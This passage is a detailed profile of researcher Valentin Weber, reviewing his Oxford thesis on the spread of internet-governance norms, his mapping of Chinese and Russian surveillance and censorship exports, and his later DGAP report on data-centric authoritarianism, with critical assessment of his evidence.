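# Valentin Weber: from Oxford cybersecurity research to the German Council on Foreign Relations

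## Doctoral research at Oxford on how internet norms spread, 2015 to 2021

Valentin Weber is a researcher who studies how states use digital technology to control people, and how that technology, along with the ideas that justify it, moves from one country to another. China is his main subject. He works at the German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP, after its German name), a foreign policy think tank in Berlin. Before that he wrote a doctorate at the University of Oxford on the contest between American, Chinese and Russian ideas about who should govern the internet. His main posts so far:

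- 2015: enters Oxford's Centre for Doctoral Training in Cyber Security.
- By December 2017, until at least August 2021: research affiliate at Oxford's Centre for Technology and Global Affairs.
- 2019: senior fellow at Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, with a fellowship on information controls from the Open Technology Fund.
- By August 2023: senior research fellow at DGAP.
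- Summer 2023: visiting researcher at Columbia University's School of International and Public Affairs.
- January to March 2026: visiting fellow at the Institute for National Defense and Security Research in Taipei, on a fellowship from Taiwan's foreign ministry.

### Education and supervisors

Weber studied at Sciences Po in Paris, the London School of Economics (LSE) and Johns Hopkins University, and took his doctorate in cybersecurity at Oxford, according to DGAP's profile *Dr. Valentin Weber* (last updated April 2026). The Oxford programme trains computer scientists and social scientists together. The Centre for Doctoral Training in Cyber Security's *2021 Yearbook* (2021) lists his thesis alongside work on satellite security, malware traffic and voice assistants in the home. He had a supervisor from each field: Lucas Kello, from the Department of Politics and International Relations,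 and Joss Wright, from the Oxford Internet Institute.

Weber's thesis grew out of conversations with Wright, who was then studying how Chinese censorship varied by region. They went on to discuss how Russia and China each handle information controls (the technologies, laws and practices a state uses to censor, filter or monitor communication), and this comparison became the subject of the thesis. Weber described the conversations in a 2025 interview with He Liu, a researcher at Stanford's Hoover Institution, which was published in Chinese as *数据中心型专制主义与民主的数字未来* ("Data-centric authoritarianism and democracy's digital future").

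His bylines, the yearbook and university pages list him as a "research affiliate" of the Centre for Technology and Global Affairs. In a 2018 journal article, which the centre summarises in *Linking Cyber Strategy with Grand Strategy*, he argued that American cyber strategy had little connection with American grand strategy, the plan by which a state combines military, economic and political means to pursue its largest aims. His three case studies from the Obama years showed those means being used in isolation from one another. In his thesis, he went on to treat the spread of technology abroad as an instrument of state power.

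The yearbook, correct as of August 2021, lists his thesis as submitted. He had his doctorate by August 2023, when a profile in Internationale Politik, DGAP's magazine, mentioned it.

### The argument of the thesis

Weber called the thesis *The Diffusion of Cyber Norms: Technospheres, Sovereignty, and Power*. A cyber norm is a shared expectation about how states should behave in, or govern, digital networks. Researchers often study norms of restraint between states, and Jacqueline Eggenschwiler, whose thesis appears in the same yearbook, did so. Weber took up norms about how a state governs its own part of the internet, and he distinguished three of them. Internet freedom, which the United States promoted, holds that governments should regulate online information and markets only lightly. Internet sovereignty holds that each state should control the internet within its borders, and it comes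 in a Chinese and a Russian variant. With detail from his articles of the same years, the three compare like this:

| | Internet freedom | Chinese internet sovereignty | Russian internet sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who governs | Companies and other non-state actors, under light rules | The state, with large domestic platforms doing much of the censoring | The state, chiefly through law and intimidation |
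| Typical means | Open markets, loose content rules | Real-time filtering, human censors, bans on foreign platforms | Prosecutions, visits from the security service, paid trolls; more filtering after 2012 |
| Where its promoter pushed it | Worldwide | Countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme | The Commonwealth of Independent States, a grouping of former Soviet republics |

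His account begins in the 1980s. American governments wanted economic power and the spread of democracy, other countries wanted the economic benefits of the internet, and those that imported the technology also adopted its loose market and content rules. People later used connected devices to organise protests across the Middle East, Latin America, Africa and Asia, and leaders with authoritarian leanings began to see the open internet as a threat to their survival. They turned to China and Russia, which had developed information controls early and could offer equipment and techniques. Chinese and Russian leaders also pushed their norms into the regions they already regarded as their spheres of influence.

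Weber's explanation is based on neoclassical realism. Realists in international relations explain what states do by the distribution of power among them. Neoclassical realists add that outside pressure becomes policy only through leaders who perceive it, correctly or not, and through the domestic institutions they have to work with. Two states in the same position can therefore act differently. Weber focused mainly on how importing governments perceived threats and how exporting governments perceived their neighbourhoods.

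In the last step, Weber turned to sovereignty, using three terms familiar from the work of the political scientist Stephen Krasner. Westphalian sovereignty is a state's freedom from outside authority on its territory. Domestic sovereignty is its effective control over what happens there, and interdependence sovereignty is its control over what crosses the border. Weber concluded that the United States, China and Russia had all weakened other countries' Westphalian sovereignty and shaped the other two kinds. A government that buys a foreign filtering system in the name of sovereignty may well gain control over its citizens and borders, but it also lets another power into its networks.

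### The 2017 forecast and Russia's turn towards China

Weber had already drawn on this comparison in December 2017, in *Why China's Internet Censorship Model Will Prevail Over Russia's*, to predict that autocrats would choose between the two models based on ambition, meaning how much information the system can filter, and on technology and service. Chinese censors deleted posts as they appeared and blocked whole platforms. The Russian authorities relied on scaring people out of posting and drowning out those who still did, using hundreds of trolls in St Petersburg who earned about $800 a month. Russian firms such as Protei sold to some former Soviet states, but buyers further away held back. Weber suggested this might be because Russian equipment seemed less advanced or more expensive. Chinese equipment or advice had reached Vietnam, Thailand, Sri Lanka, Zambia, Zimbabwe and Ethiopia, where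 Huawei and ZTE had a $1.6 billion telecommunications contract. Both firms had also helped build Russia's own controls.

The evidence for this was thin. Weber listed countries that fitted the argument without counting those that didn't, and some entries rested on suspicion. For example, he wrote only that the two firms were suspected of helping to monitor Ethiopians. The point about Russia's own dependence proved the most fruitful.

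In *The Sinicization of Russia's Cyber Sovereignty Model* (April 2020), Weber argued that the Russian government had been copying China since the mass protests of 2012. It had moved from blanket blocking to deep packet inspection, which examines traffic as it passes and allows finer censorship, and had cracked down on VPNs, which disguise where traffic is going. The two governments had signed a cybersecurity treaty in 2015 and another in 2019 on "illegal online content". But Russia lacked the huge domestic market and appealing home-grown platforms that had made the Chinese system work. It was also behind schedule in installing the inspection equipment, and its attempt to ban the messaging app Telegram failed.

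Weber expected the imitation to weaken Russia internationally as well. Facial recognition cameras in Russian cities ran Russian software on Chinese hardware, which made them vulnerable to Chinese spying. Huawei and the Chinese firm CITIC Guoan had pledged $1 billion for surveillance infrastructure in Uzbekistan, part of a region where Russia had long held influence. Because Russia was itself copying China, he thought governments that still copied Russia would eventually turn to China directly.

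Events in Russia have largely borne him out. Margarita Zavadskaya (2026), in *Russia's new digital authoritarianism*, divides Russian internet control into four stages: selective blacklists from 2012 to 2018, state control of network infrastructure from 2019, tests of whitelists and targeted shutdowns from 2025, and, since spring 2026, disruption frequent enough to damage banking and public services. Unlike a blacklist, a whitelist blocks everything officials have not approved. The state also steers Russians towards domestic services such as VK and the messenger Max, much as China did with its own platforms. China's share of Russia's imports of goods rose from 23% in 2021 to 57% in 2024, though that figure covers all goods and is only a loose measure of digital dependence.

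The obstacles he named in 2020 also remain. The National Endowment for Democracy's *Digital Directions* (2022) makes the general point that regimes which switch to the Chinese model "mid-game", after years of open networks, struggle to make it work; Russia's RuTube never displaced YouTube. Zavadskaya describes a "control trap" in which officials tighten controls, the network gets worse, users find ways round the controls, and officials tighten them again. On 3 April 2026 payments and cash withdrawals failed at several of the largest Russian banks, although she leaves open whether censorship equipment caused the failures.

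The forecast is much less accurate for the rest of the world. Zavadskaya reports that countries in Central Asia, Eastern Europe, Latin America, the Middle East and Africa have widely adopted Russian surveillance systems such as SORM, which gives security services direct access to telephone and internet traffic. In many of these countries, SORM is the baseline for national monitoring. This is hard to reconcile with the reluctant buyers of 2017. According to an article from American University, states near Russia import SORM and also copy Russia's surveillance laws, and policymakers in Brazil, India and Turkey have discussed provisions resembling parts of the Russian approach.

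Weber's two criteria help explain the miss. He judged the models as products, by their filtering power and by their price and support, but much of the Russian approach needs no product, and a government can copy a vague law for free. *The Russian Model of Digital Control and Its Significance*, an abstract from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, describes the approach as a distinct alternative to the Great Firewall that works through vague laws, exemplary prosecutions and proxies, and is easier to deny. Zavadskaya argues that China supplies surveillance infrastructure while Russia supplies cheaper methods of manipulation and coercion. She adds that the two countries learn from each other, since Russia's wartime shutdowns let Chinese officials watch a stress test they would not want to run at home.

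The evidence from diplomacy is similarly mixed. Song and Pehamberger (2026) find that Russian diplomats at the United Nations have largely supported Chinese drafts on internet governance and have had a less specific plan of their own. But as Weber noted, a Russian resolution in 2018 created a second UN working group on cybersecurity alongside the existing one, splitting the discussion of norms in two.

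### Technospheres

Also in April 2020, Weber set out the concept that gives the thesis its subtitle in the LSE paper *Making Sense of Technological Spheres of Influence*. Put simply, a technological sphere of influence, or technosphere, is the group of countries where one power's technology, techniques and rules prevail. Weber defines it more loosely, as areas where an outside power has a privileged but not exclusive ability to control technology, predominant influence over how it is governed, or both.

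The privilege comes from being the supplier. American and German intelligence agencies secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines, and used it to spy on dozens of countries, including Argentina during the Falklands War. The privilege is not exclusive, though. American agencies may have a head start in getting into an American-made router, but Iranian or Chinese hackers can still break in.

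Weber places a country in the core of a power's technosphere if that power both supplies its technology and influences its rules, and in the periphery if it only supplies the technology. Japan belongs to the American core because it shut Huawei and ZTE out of its 5G networks and backs a model of internet governance that includes companies and civil society. Thailand is moving into the Chinese core. Huawei had close to a monopoly on mobile internet supply there, Chinese firms equipped the police, a $297 million agreement in 2013 brought in China's satellite navigation system, and Thai cybersecurity law and censorship largely resembled China's. Britain fitted neither core, since in January 2020 it let Huawei build part of its 5G network while remaining one of the most vocal advocates of online freedom. Weber approved of this mixture. He wanted European states to vet critical technology jointly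 and cap any one supplier's share rather than exclude Huawei and ZTE, because excluding them would remove 40% of the competition.

The technosphere concept is less useful for describing countries outside the core. Weber places most countries in both the American and the Chinese periphery, which reveals little about any of them. He also treats Russia inconsistently. In the LSE paper, he describes it as a waning power with almost no companies selling technology abroad, and the only technospheres are American and Chinese. In the thesis abstract, Russia has its own technosphere. The thesis is more convincing on this point, given how widely SORM has spread.

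### Perception and price

Thailand is also the hardest case for Weber's thesis that governments import controls because they feel threatened. In the LSE paper, he writes that Thailand and Malaysia rely on China because its technology is cheap and often comes with development aid and infrastructure projects, not because they are hostile to the United States. Both can be true, since a government may fear its own citizens and still choose a supplier on price. But while perceived threat can explain why a government wants to filter and monitor, it explains much less well why it buys from Huawei rather than Protei. To explain that choice, Weber relies in his own articles on cost, quality and finance.

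A purchase also doesn't prove that anyone felt threatened. In the 2025 interview, Weber said that Ecuador used its Chinese city surveillance system mainly to dispatch police cars, and that French and German cities had also bought Chinese smart-city technology. Several London boroughs use cameras from the Chinese maker Hikvision, but Britain has not embraced internet sovereignty, so equipment imports are a poor measure of whether a country has adopted it.

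The exporters' motives are even harder to separate. Huawei and ZTE sell for profit, the Belt and Road Initiative is both commercial and political, and Weber lists economic power among America's own reasons for promoting internet freedom. A realist can reply that wealth is part of power, which saves the theory but makes it difficult to refute. Persuasion may also matter as much as either motive. McKune (2018) describes Chinese officials presenting internet sovereignty to developing countries as an already accepted principle that protects their interests, which a government could find attractive even without protests at home. Chen and Gao (2024), in *Norm diffusion in cyber governance*, likewise treat China as a possible "norm entrepreneur", an actor that persuades others to adopt a new standard.

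Perception stands out most clearly in Russia's case. Nocetti, writing in *International Affairs*, traces Moscow's position on internet governance partly to the domestic strains of 2011–12 and to fear of an Arab Spring at home. The government tightened controls after that scare and has kept tightening them at a visible cost to its own economy, which a government trying to save money would not do. For a country like Thailand, where cheap equipment and heavy censorship arrived together, one would have to know whether the government ordered filtering systems soon after unrest or took whatever came with the loan.

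## The 2019 fellowship at Harvard and the map of Chinese and Russian controls

While still working on his thesis, Weber spent part of 2019 at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, tracing which countries Chinese and Russian information controls had reached. The Open Technology Fund, which the US Congress finances through the US Agency for Global Media, paid for his time. In 2019 the fund was still part of Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster that Congress also funds and that disclosed the connection in its article on Weber's findings, *Global Freedom Declines as Chinese, Russian Info Control Practices Spread, Says Study*.

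Weber's full title, Open Technology Fund Senior Fellow in Information Controls at the Berkman Klein Center, refers to a single appointment. The Open Technology Fund created the fellowship programme in 2014 to pay researchers who work inside an established host organisation. Ronald Deibert, director of the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, said at the time that applicants would propose a project and pick a host, which would then choose its fellows. Weber's fellowship lasted six months, according to the fund's summary of his research, which the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) published under the title *The Growing Global Reach of Chinese and Russian Information Controls*. His profiles at DGAP, the Journal of Democracy and Lawfare list Berkman Klein but no post at the Harvard Kennedy School's Belfer Center.

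### How Weber defined the two models

The fellowship's main result was a working paper, *The Worldwide Web of Chinese and Russian Information Controls*, published in September 2019. In it Weber argues that surveillance makes all other information controls possible. A government has to know what people read and write before it can block a page, steer a conversation or threaten a particular critic. Even a fake camera can frighten people. The other controls are censorship, self-censorship and "strategic information dissemination", by which he means propaganda and disinformation. A country's model depends on how heavily it relies on each control and how many tools it has.

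In this scheme, Russia depends on surveillance, self-censorship and propaganda. SORM had grown by then to cover social media and Wi-Fi, and the laws around it are meant to remind people that someone may be listening. China depends on censorship and propaganda, supported by far more surveillance equipment than Russia has. Up to two million commentators write around 450 million posts a year, mainly to move discussion away from controversy. Chinese officials reserve intimidation largely for elites and for people such as VPN sellers.

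Weber admits that the models overlap, since Russia also keeps a list of banned sites and China also jails people as a warning to others. He gives no way to measure how heavily a government relies on each control, so it is hard to tell whether a third country has moved towards either model. The paper has graphs of Zimbabwe before and after Chinese controls arrived, but he labels them hypothetical because he hadn't studied the country in enough depth.

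### Tracing exports to 110 countries

Weber traced the exports using company reports, newspaper and journal articles, laws and technical measurements of networks. He put a country on the map if he found any one of three indicators.

| Indicator | What he counted | Countries, from China | Countries, from Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Surveillance or filtering equipment that police or other authorities were thought to run | 73 | 26 |
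| Imitation | Copying of laws or techniques | 11 | 8 |
| Training | Courses for officials, police and companies, and study trips for journalists | 75 | 0 |
| At least one of these | | 102 | 28 |

Twenty countries received controls from both, which brings the total to 110. That total includes China and Russia, because each had borrowed from the other.

Weber excluded Hikvision cameras at a Japanese public university because the police probably didn't operate them. When Huawei built a "safe city" (the company's name for a network of cameras and sensors that serves the police) in Spain, he counted the equipment but not training, because no document mentioned training. To detect some equipment directly, he and three computer scientists searched public measurement data for a tag that certain Huawei middleboxes leave in web traffic. A middlebox sits in a network between users and the sites they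 visit, and can inspect or block traffic. The researchers found the tag in Colombia, Cuba, Italy, Mexico, Nigeria, Pakistan, Spain and Turkey.

He used the same indicators to judge depth. A country with all three from China belonged to the core of the Chinese technosphere. For Russia two were enough, because he had found no substantial evidence of Russian training abroad. The Russian core consisted of Azerbaijan, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Ukraine and Uzbekistan. The paper examines the Chinese core country by country: Egypt, Iran, Malaysia, Russia, Tanzania, Thailand, Uganda, Venezuela, Zambia and Zimbabwe. (Radio Free Asia counted nine cases, but there are ten.)

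### Tanzania

Weber presents Tanzania as a nearly linear progression from equipment to training to imitation. In 2014 Huawei announced that it had set up a safe city there. In 2015 Dahua, a camera maker from Hangzhou, equipped the presidential office in Zanzibar with cameras that could recognise faces and sounds. In 2016 Tanzanian journalists joined a media fellowship run by the China Public Diplomacy Association.

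The evidence that Tanzania imitated China is a speech by a deputy minister, Edwin Ngonyani, at a round table that the Tanzanian government held with China's internet regulator. Ngonyani praised China for blocking foreign social media and replacing them with its own, but added, "We aren't there yet." Tanzania had not copied the Chinese system when he spoke, so Weber's definition of imitation as the replication of laws and techniques doesn't really fit. Weber counted announced intentions as well. The order of events is also weak evidence of cause, because a government that already wanted tighter control might have bought the cameras, accepted the fellowships and admired the Great Firewall for that reason.

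Other core countries have the same problem. Malaysia qualifies partly because a former deputy prime minister called Chinese surveillance worth imitating, and Zambia because a minister said the country was following "the China way". The evidence for Egypt and Thailand is much stronger. Egypt signed a cybercrime treaty with China in 2014 and four years later passed a social media law that, in Weber's reading, follows Chinese practice. Thailand's cybersecurity law, modelled on China's, lets officials inspect private premises. Weber treats imitation as the sign of deep influence, so which countries count as core depends on the indicator with the weakest evidence.

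### What the number 110 measures

The headline figure measures reach, counting each country equally however many indicators it showed. Of the 102 countries on the Chinese list, just over half showed only one indicator and ten showed all three. Weber recorded no Chinese equipment in 29 of the 102. Antigua and Barbuda, listed because its journalists took part in a Chinese media programme, counts as much as Iran, where Huawei and ZTE sold equipment for intercepting phones and other communications.

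The fund that paid for the research wrongly stated, in a summary carried by GIJN, that 110 countries had imported surveillance or censorship technology. Weber's table lists 73 countries with Chinese equipment and 26 with Russian, and some had both, so the total is fewer than 99. Security Magazine's *Research Reveals How China and Russia Approach Surveillance* repeated the figure of 110 without checking it. Radio Free Asia's coverage was not independent, because the broadcaster is tied to the fund, but it correctly reported that the countries had "bought, imitated, or been trained". The fund also offered the paper in Chinese and Russian.

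A Brookings policy brief from August 2019, a month before Weber's paper, used a narrower definition and reported that China had exported surveillance and monitoring systems to "at least 18 countries" (Polyakova and Meserole, 2019). Weber's closest comparable figure, 73 countries for equipment, is still four times as high. He included Hikvision cameras on buses in Suez and AI traffic control in Kuala Lumpur, so the size of his count depends heavily on whether such systems are considered information controls.

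Democracies were the largest group of recipients, with 41 countries. Another 37 were authoritarian states, 24 were hybrid regimes, which mix elections with authoritarian practices, and eight had no rating. Regime type made a clear difference only to imitation, where Malaysia was the only democracy among 19 imitators. Weber sensibly concluded that democracies can hardly condemn the trade without hypocrisy, since they buy and sell the same equipment. He advised them to start at home by restricting tools such as facial recognition, as San Francisco had done, and by leaving encryption alone. However, he did not map American, European or Israeli exports, so his figures can't show whether Chinese and Russian sales were unusual.

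The paper contains much less about effects. Weber argues that exporters gain political influence, revenue and intelligence, but the evidence for intelligence consists of allegations, for example that China drew data from computers in the African Union headquarters it had built in Addis Ababa. He reports a few uses of these systems against people living under them, writing that Huawei helped the Ugandan government access the encrypted communications of opposition figures, and that its employees allegedly helped Zambia's government intercept those of journalists and opposition groups. For most countries on the map, though, he records the arrival of controls but doesn't show how the government used them.

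### The Belt and Road and the former Soviet states

Weber used "interconnectedness", the density of economic, political and social ties between two countries, to explain which countries received which controls. He adapted the idea from the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way, who had found democratisation more likely in countries with close ties to the West. As a proxy for close ties, he used membership of the Belt and Road Initiative for China and of the Commonwealth of Independent States for Russia. He found no case in which China or Russia had pressured a government into adopting controls, and concluded that importers wanted them.

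Belt and Road members were more likely to have received Chinese controls than other countries, at about 61% compared with roughly a third. Weber reports that 82% of the countries with Chinese controls, 84 out of 102, belonged to the initiative, but this figure makes the association look stronger than it is because the initiative already had 138 members, about seven in ten of the world's countries.

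Some of this activity was part of the Belt and Road Initiative itself. Chinese organisers ran media training under the Belt and Road label, and China's Ministry of Public Security instructed Meiya Pico, a company that teaches police to extract data from phones and computers, to train member countries. Weber saved a company web page from April 2019 that named the ministry; by September the company had removed the reference. Some of the trade is older than the initiative, which began in 2013. Zimbabwe was reportedly discussing interception equipment with China in 2005, and Venezuelan officials went to Shenzhen in 2008 to study identity cards.

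Seven of the eight Commonwealth members Weber lists besides Russia had Russian controls, so the Russian finding is stronger than their share of the 28 recipients suggests. All six countries in the Russian core were current or former members. Many of them had inherited Soviet institutions along with their ties to Moscow, so membership alone can't separate the effects of the two.

A later statistical study of ten Southeast Asian countries tested whether those that had imported Chinese AI went on to do more business under the Digital Silk Road, the digital branch of the Belt and Road. It used a RAND Corporation database to identify which countries had received AI projects with Chinese state finance between 2006 and 2017, then compared the number of Digital Silk Road projects in those countries and the rest from 2018 to 2020. Past importers did not have significantly more projects, but countries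 with higher economic freedom scores did, with each point on the index associated with 0.2 to 0.3 more projects a year.

This doesn't contradict Weber, who asked where controls had spread and why. The AI projects included ultrasound machines for Cambodia and an earthquake monitoring network for Laos, and the outcome measured was commercial activity, not repression. With only 29 yearly observations, the study could easily have missed a real effect. The choice of data also affects which countries appear. RAND's list covers only projects with state support, and the three importers it lists in the region are Cambodia, Indonesia and Laos. It leaves out Malaysia and Thailand, the two Southeast Asian countries in Weber's Chinese core.

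### Measuring censorship directly

Weber's other 2019 study is narrower but much closer to what users experience. In *Shedding Light on Mobile App Store Censorship*, Ververis, Isaakidis, Weber and Benjamin Fabian checked which apps people could find in different countries. They searched the Google, Apple and Tencent app stores for VPNs and for apps that governments were known to block, setting the country in their requests to Google and Apple. They compared some results with data from the Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI), whose volunteers test for blocking from their own connections. LinkedIn's page in the Google store, for instance, was inaccessible from at least 52 Russian networks.

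Russia and China both restricted VPNs by law in 2017, with very different effects. A search for "VPN" in Apple's Russian store returned 199 results, about as many as in most countries, and they included the major providers. The Chinese store returned 54, of which fewer than five were VPN apps, and Tencent's store returned none. This is good evidence for the contrast Weber draws between the two models, but it comes from a single moment and from stores that covered only about half of app distribution in Russia and 30% in China. The four authors also couldn't tell which apps companies had removed at a government's request, and they called on the stores to publish that information.

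Weber and Ververis later measured exports directly too. In *China's Surveillance State* (August 2021), they reported 1,799 Huawei middleboxes in 69 countries and found them blocking websites in 17, including a radio station's site in Burundi and an LGBT site in Oman. Unlike the map of 110 countries, these results distinguish the technology's reach from its use. The 17 countries also include Germany, Italy and Spain, so blocking alone doesn't make a country authoritarian. The tests showed blocking on particular networks, not across whole countries. The parent company of Top10VPN, a VPN review site, funded the work and had an obvious interest in the subject.

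In *How China's Huawei technology is being used to censor news*, the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ) asked Weber and Ververis why the number of blocking countries had risen from seven in their 2019 work. Ververis said that censorship had increased but that they also had more data. Weber said that Huawei, like other companies, sold wherever it could make money, and mentioned the American firm Blue Coat as another that had sold to questionable regimes.

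Firmer evidence of Chinese exports came in September 2025, when someone leaked 600 gigabytes of internal documents about the Great Firewall. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road*, the documents include source code and field-test reports, and show Chinese suppliers packaging the firewall as a ready-made system for partner countries. Sobolik, in *Tearing Down China’s Great Firewall*, names the exporter as Geedge Networks and places it in Pakistan, Myanmar, Kazakhstan and Ethiopia. Weber's 2019 map included all four countries, with two Chinese indicators each, which put them outside the core and below Malaysia and Zambia.

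## Research at DGAP and the idea of data-centric authoritarianism, 2021 to 2025

After Oxford, Weber joined the think tank DGAP. Its research institute has around 75 experts, about half of them permanent staff, who advise political decision-makers through publications, public debates and confidential briefings. His DGAP profiles don't give a joining date, but he probably joined between October 2020 and April 2022, and most likely after August 2021, when Oxford still listed him as an affiliate. He is described in an undated author note at Just Security, an online law and policy journal, as a research fellow in DGAP's Technology and Global Affairs Program, which launched in October 2020 (DGAP 2020). He published a DGAP policy brief on European cyber defence in April 2022.

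He led DGAP's *Norms in Cyberspace* project, which followed the United Nations talks on how states should behave online. His thesis had not covered such norms of restraint. In *How German (Cyber)diplomacy Can Strengthen Norms in a World of Rule-Breakers*, Weber (2023) proposed that the United States, China and European states promise not to attack one another's early warning satellites, nuclear command systems or power grids in peacetime. When the talks ended in July 2025, Weber (2025) partly blamed Western governments for how little the talks had achieved, in *A Lack of Action in UN Cyber Discussions*. He spent the summer of 2023 at Columbia University, though DGAP doesn't say what he worked on there.

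Weber and Greg Walton, who had written about Chinese surveillance since 2001, examined whether China's facial recognition still depended on European suppliers. Their chapter appeared in *Reverse Dependency*, a collection edited by Rühlig (2024). Foreign makers held 80% of China's video surveillance market around 2012. Of 2,202 central government procurement notices that mentioned facial recognition between 2013 and 2020, only 42, or 1.9%, mentioned a known EU manufacturer. The count may miss European parts that Chinese contractors bought themselves, but the decline is clear. The main remaining dependence was on ASML, the Dutch company whose machines are needed to make the most advanced chips. The collection as a whole looks for ways to make Europe indispensable to China, but Walton and Weber rejected that aim for facial recognition on ethical grounds and called for tighter export controls.

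### What the term means

In February 2025 the National Endowment for Democracy, a foundation funded by the US Congress, published *Data-Centric Authoritarianism*, Weber's report on where Chinese surveillance was heading. Weber (2025) argues that the Chinese Communist Party is collecting unprecedented types and volumes of data from public and private sources, and using AI to control a whole population with it.

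Weber drew the contrast with digital authoritarianism most sharply in the interview he published with He that summer. Digital authoritarianism, he said, happens mainly online, as when officials censor social media or track payments on Alipay, while data-centric authoritarianism affects people offline. For example, the authorities might use a phone's location to find someone and order her not to leave an area. Data-centric authoritarianism also depends on merging records that were once kept in separate systems.

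The contrast works well for cameras and phones but less well for some of the report's other subjects, since Weber himself gives watching payments as an example of the older kind. The report's four technologies are linked by what they do with data. AI interprets it, while brain-monitoring devices and virtual reality headsets create new kinds of it. Quantum computers could unlock data that encryption now protects, and a state digital currency gathers financial data in one place. Weber and his editors chose the four after a workshop in 2024 because they seemed to have the greatest potential effect on human rights. They left out robots, satellites and DNA sequencing.

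### How a city brain works

Weber said in the interview that he first came across the term "city brain" several years earlier, when people thought it sounded like science fiction. A city brain feeds ordinary municipal data from traffic cameras, energy meters and city records into a cloud platform, where software combines the data, looks for patterns and builds a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the city. In a command centre, officials see pedestrians, vehicles, buildings and police units on a map. The algorithms help them decide where to send officers and distinguish a protest they can ignore from one that threatens the regime. In Hangzhou, the system also clears a path through traffic for police vehicles.

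Weber infers that protests in such a city have less time to form before the police break them up. His source for the faster response in Hangzhou is a 2018 post on the website of Alibaba, which sells the system. City brains also do much that is unrelated to dissent, such as managing traffic and monitoring river pollution. His strongest example of data restricting people's movements is Xinjiang, where the authorities link facial recognition cameras to algorithms that control where people may go.

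Hundreds of Chinese cities have a city brain. In 2018, Kuala Lumpur became the first foreign city to import one, to manage traffic. Weber expects many Chinese smart-city projects abroad to develop in the same direction, and gives Barcelona as an example. Lenovo announced in November 2024 that it would bring generative AI there to search and summarise video footage. The product runs on software from the American company Nvidia.

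### Brain data, quantum computers and digital money

The other three technologies were much further from everyday use in repression. Employers already use wearable neurotechnology to monitor fatigue, and Chinese researchers have tried it on pupils in classrooms. Police use was still at the research stage. In December 2023, a researcher at the People's Police University of China discussed brainwave monitors as an improved lie detector, although Weber notes that devices worn outside the skull are very inaccurate. He treats the hijacking of brain implants to alter voters' memories as the most speculative danger.

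China and Russia have tested quantum communication through a Chinese satellite. When Weber wrote, no quantum computer could break the encryption then in use, but he cited an estimate that one might in the early 2030s. Dissidents already have reason to worry, because governments may be storing encrypted messages to read later.

China's digital currency, the e-CNY, is in use, but most consumers have stayed with Alipay and WeChat Pay. If people adopted it widely, the state could see payments without asking a company for the data, and could block a person's purchases. At *Digital Authoritarianism and Strategies to Promote a Democratic Digital Future*, a 2025 Hoover Institution panel on the report, the former Hong Kong legislator Charles Mok pointed out that the party already controls Alipay and could nationalise it. Within China, then, the currency would mostly speed up existing surveillance,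 as Weber acknowledges.

### Whether other countries can copy China

The report's subtitle warns that Chinese technology could "globalize repression", which depends on whether other governments can afford and use it. Polyakova and Meserole argued in 2019 that the Great Firewall and AI surveillance were too expensive for most regimes to import at scale, and that Russia's reliance on laws and intimidation would be cheaper to copy.

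Weber replies that even poor authoritarian governments, such as those of Zimbabwe and Uganda, find the money because their survival is at stake. Chinese sellers also help them with free trials, subsidised prices and state loans. Ecuador paid for surveillance equipment with oil. This is a good argument that poor countries buy Chinese equipment, but it doesn't show that they can afford anything close to the whole Chinese system, which Polyakova and Meserole doubted. The spread of Russian methods also suggests that they were right about the appeal of the cheaper model.

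In 2024 the political scientist Minxin Pei made a different objection, that China's surveillance depends mainly on a well-organised network of police and informers, which a foreign government can't buy along with the cameras. Weber answers that China isn't unusual in this respect. East Germany had one secret police officer for every 166 people, or one agent for every 6.5 people counting part-time informers. A decade ago China had about two million uniformed police, slightly under one for every 700 people. Iran's Basij militia alone had roughly a million members in a population of 89 million.

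The comparison partly misses Pei's point. He is concerned with millions of informers, many of them unpaid, and Weber's figure for China leaves them out. East Germany and Iran also don't help much with swing states, countries on the borderline between democracy and autocracy, which may never have built such a security apparatus. Weber's argument about swing states relies on training. He cites Huawei's help to Zambian officials with opposition figures' phones and Meiya Pico's courses for police in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand. He concedes that training may not make up for weaker institutions.

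His best reply is that a government doesn't need to match China to frighten its critics. A few hacked phones can do a lot of damage. This is a more modest claim than the one in the subtitle. Weber also reports that some governments with vast surveillance systems store the data and use it haphazardly against particular people, but don't draw conclusions about the population from it. By his own definition, those countries have bought the equipment for data-centric authoritarianism but don't yet practise it.

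Weber and Mok disagree about Cambodia. Weber counts its plan to route all international internet traffic through a government-controlled gateway as a win for China. At the Hoover Institution, Mok cited Cambodia as a failure because its government doesn't control the telecom companies as China's does. He added that China doesn't need to export the whole system, since Huawei and others can fill in the gaps. Weber agreed that importers couldn't copy China completely but said they were imitating its model "quite successfully". The Great Firewall documents leaked five months later support Weber's view that China is selling such systems, but Mok's doubt was about whether governments can run them.

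### More than eighty countries

Weber writes that Chinese AI surveillance products have reached over eighty countries, including democracies. The figure comes from *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, a 2023 working paper by the economist Martin Beraja and colleagues. The figure covers only products, so it isn't comparable with Weber's earlier count of 110 countries, which also included training and imitation.

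The working paper is more useful on a question the thesis left open. Beraja and colleagues found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import surveillance AI from China during domestic unrest, which supports Weber's earlier argument that governments buy such systems because they feel threatened. The finding also fits one of his explanations for why China sells them, which is that they help friendly autocrats who are more open to close security ties stay in power. He lists other benefits to China, including access to foreign data and help in catching Chinese dissidents abroad. Chinese law obliges companies to cooperate with the intelligence services, but that doesn't show how often officials use this power to demand data.

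Weber thinks it very difficult, perhaps impossible, to stop civilian technology from spreading, and most of his seven recommendations are about coping with its spread. He wants a central, regularly updated database of Chinese surveillance exports, because researchers keep their findings on dozens of separate sites. He argues that democracies should ban real-time police access to brain data, require AI systems to be transparent and fund technology that protects privacy, such as a digital euro that people can spend offline. He also wants them to slow China's progress on quantum computers, keep backdoors out of their own encryption and take a more active part in setting technical standards. He advises activists and journalists to switch to encryption that quantum computers can't break. Signal already used it when he wrote, but WhatsApp and Gmail did not.

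The database would help most with the dispute over exports, provided it recorded how governments use the equipment as well as who bought it. In the interview Weber added that Western countries should themselves sell more technology to swing states. A Western supplier can restrict a customer that turns authoritarian, but it can't do so if the customer buys from China.

### From cities to the whole country

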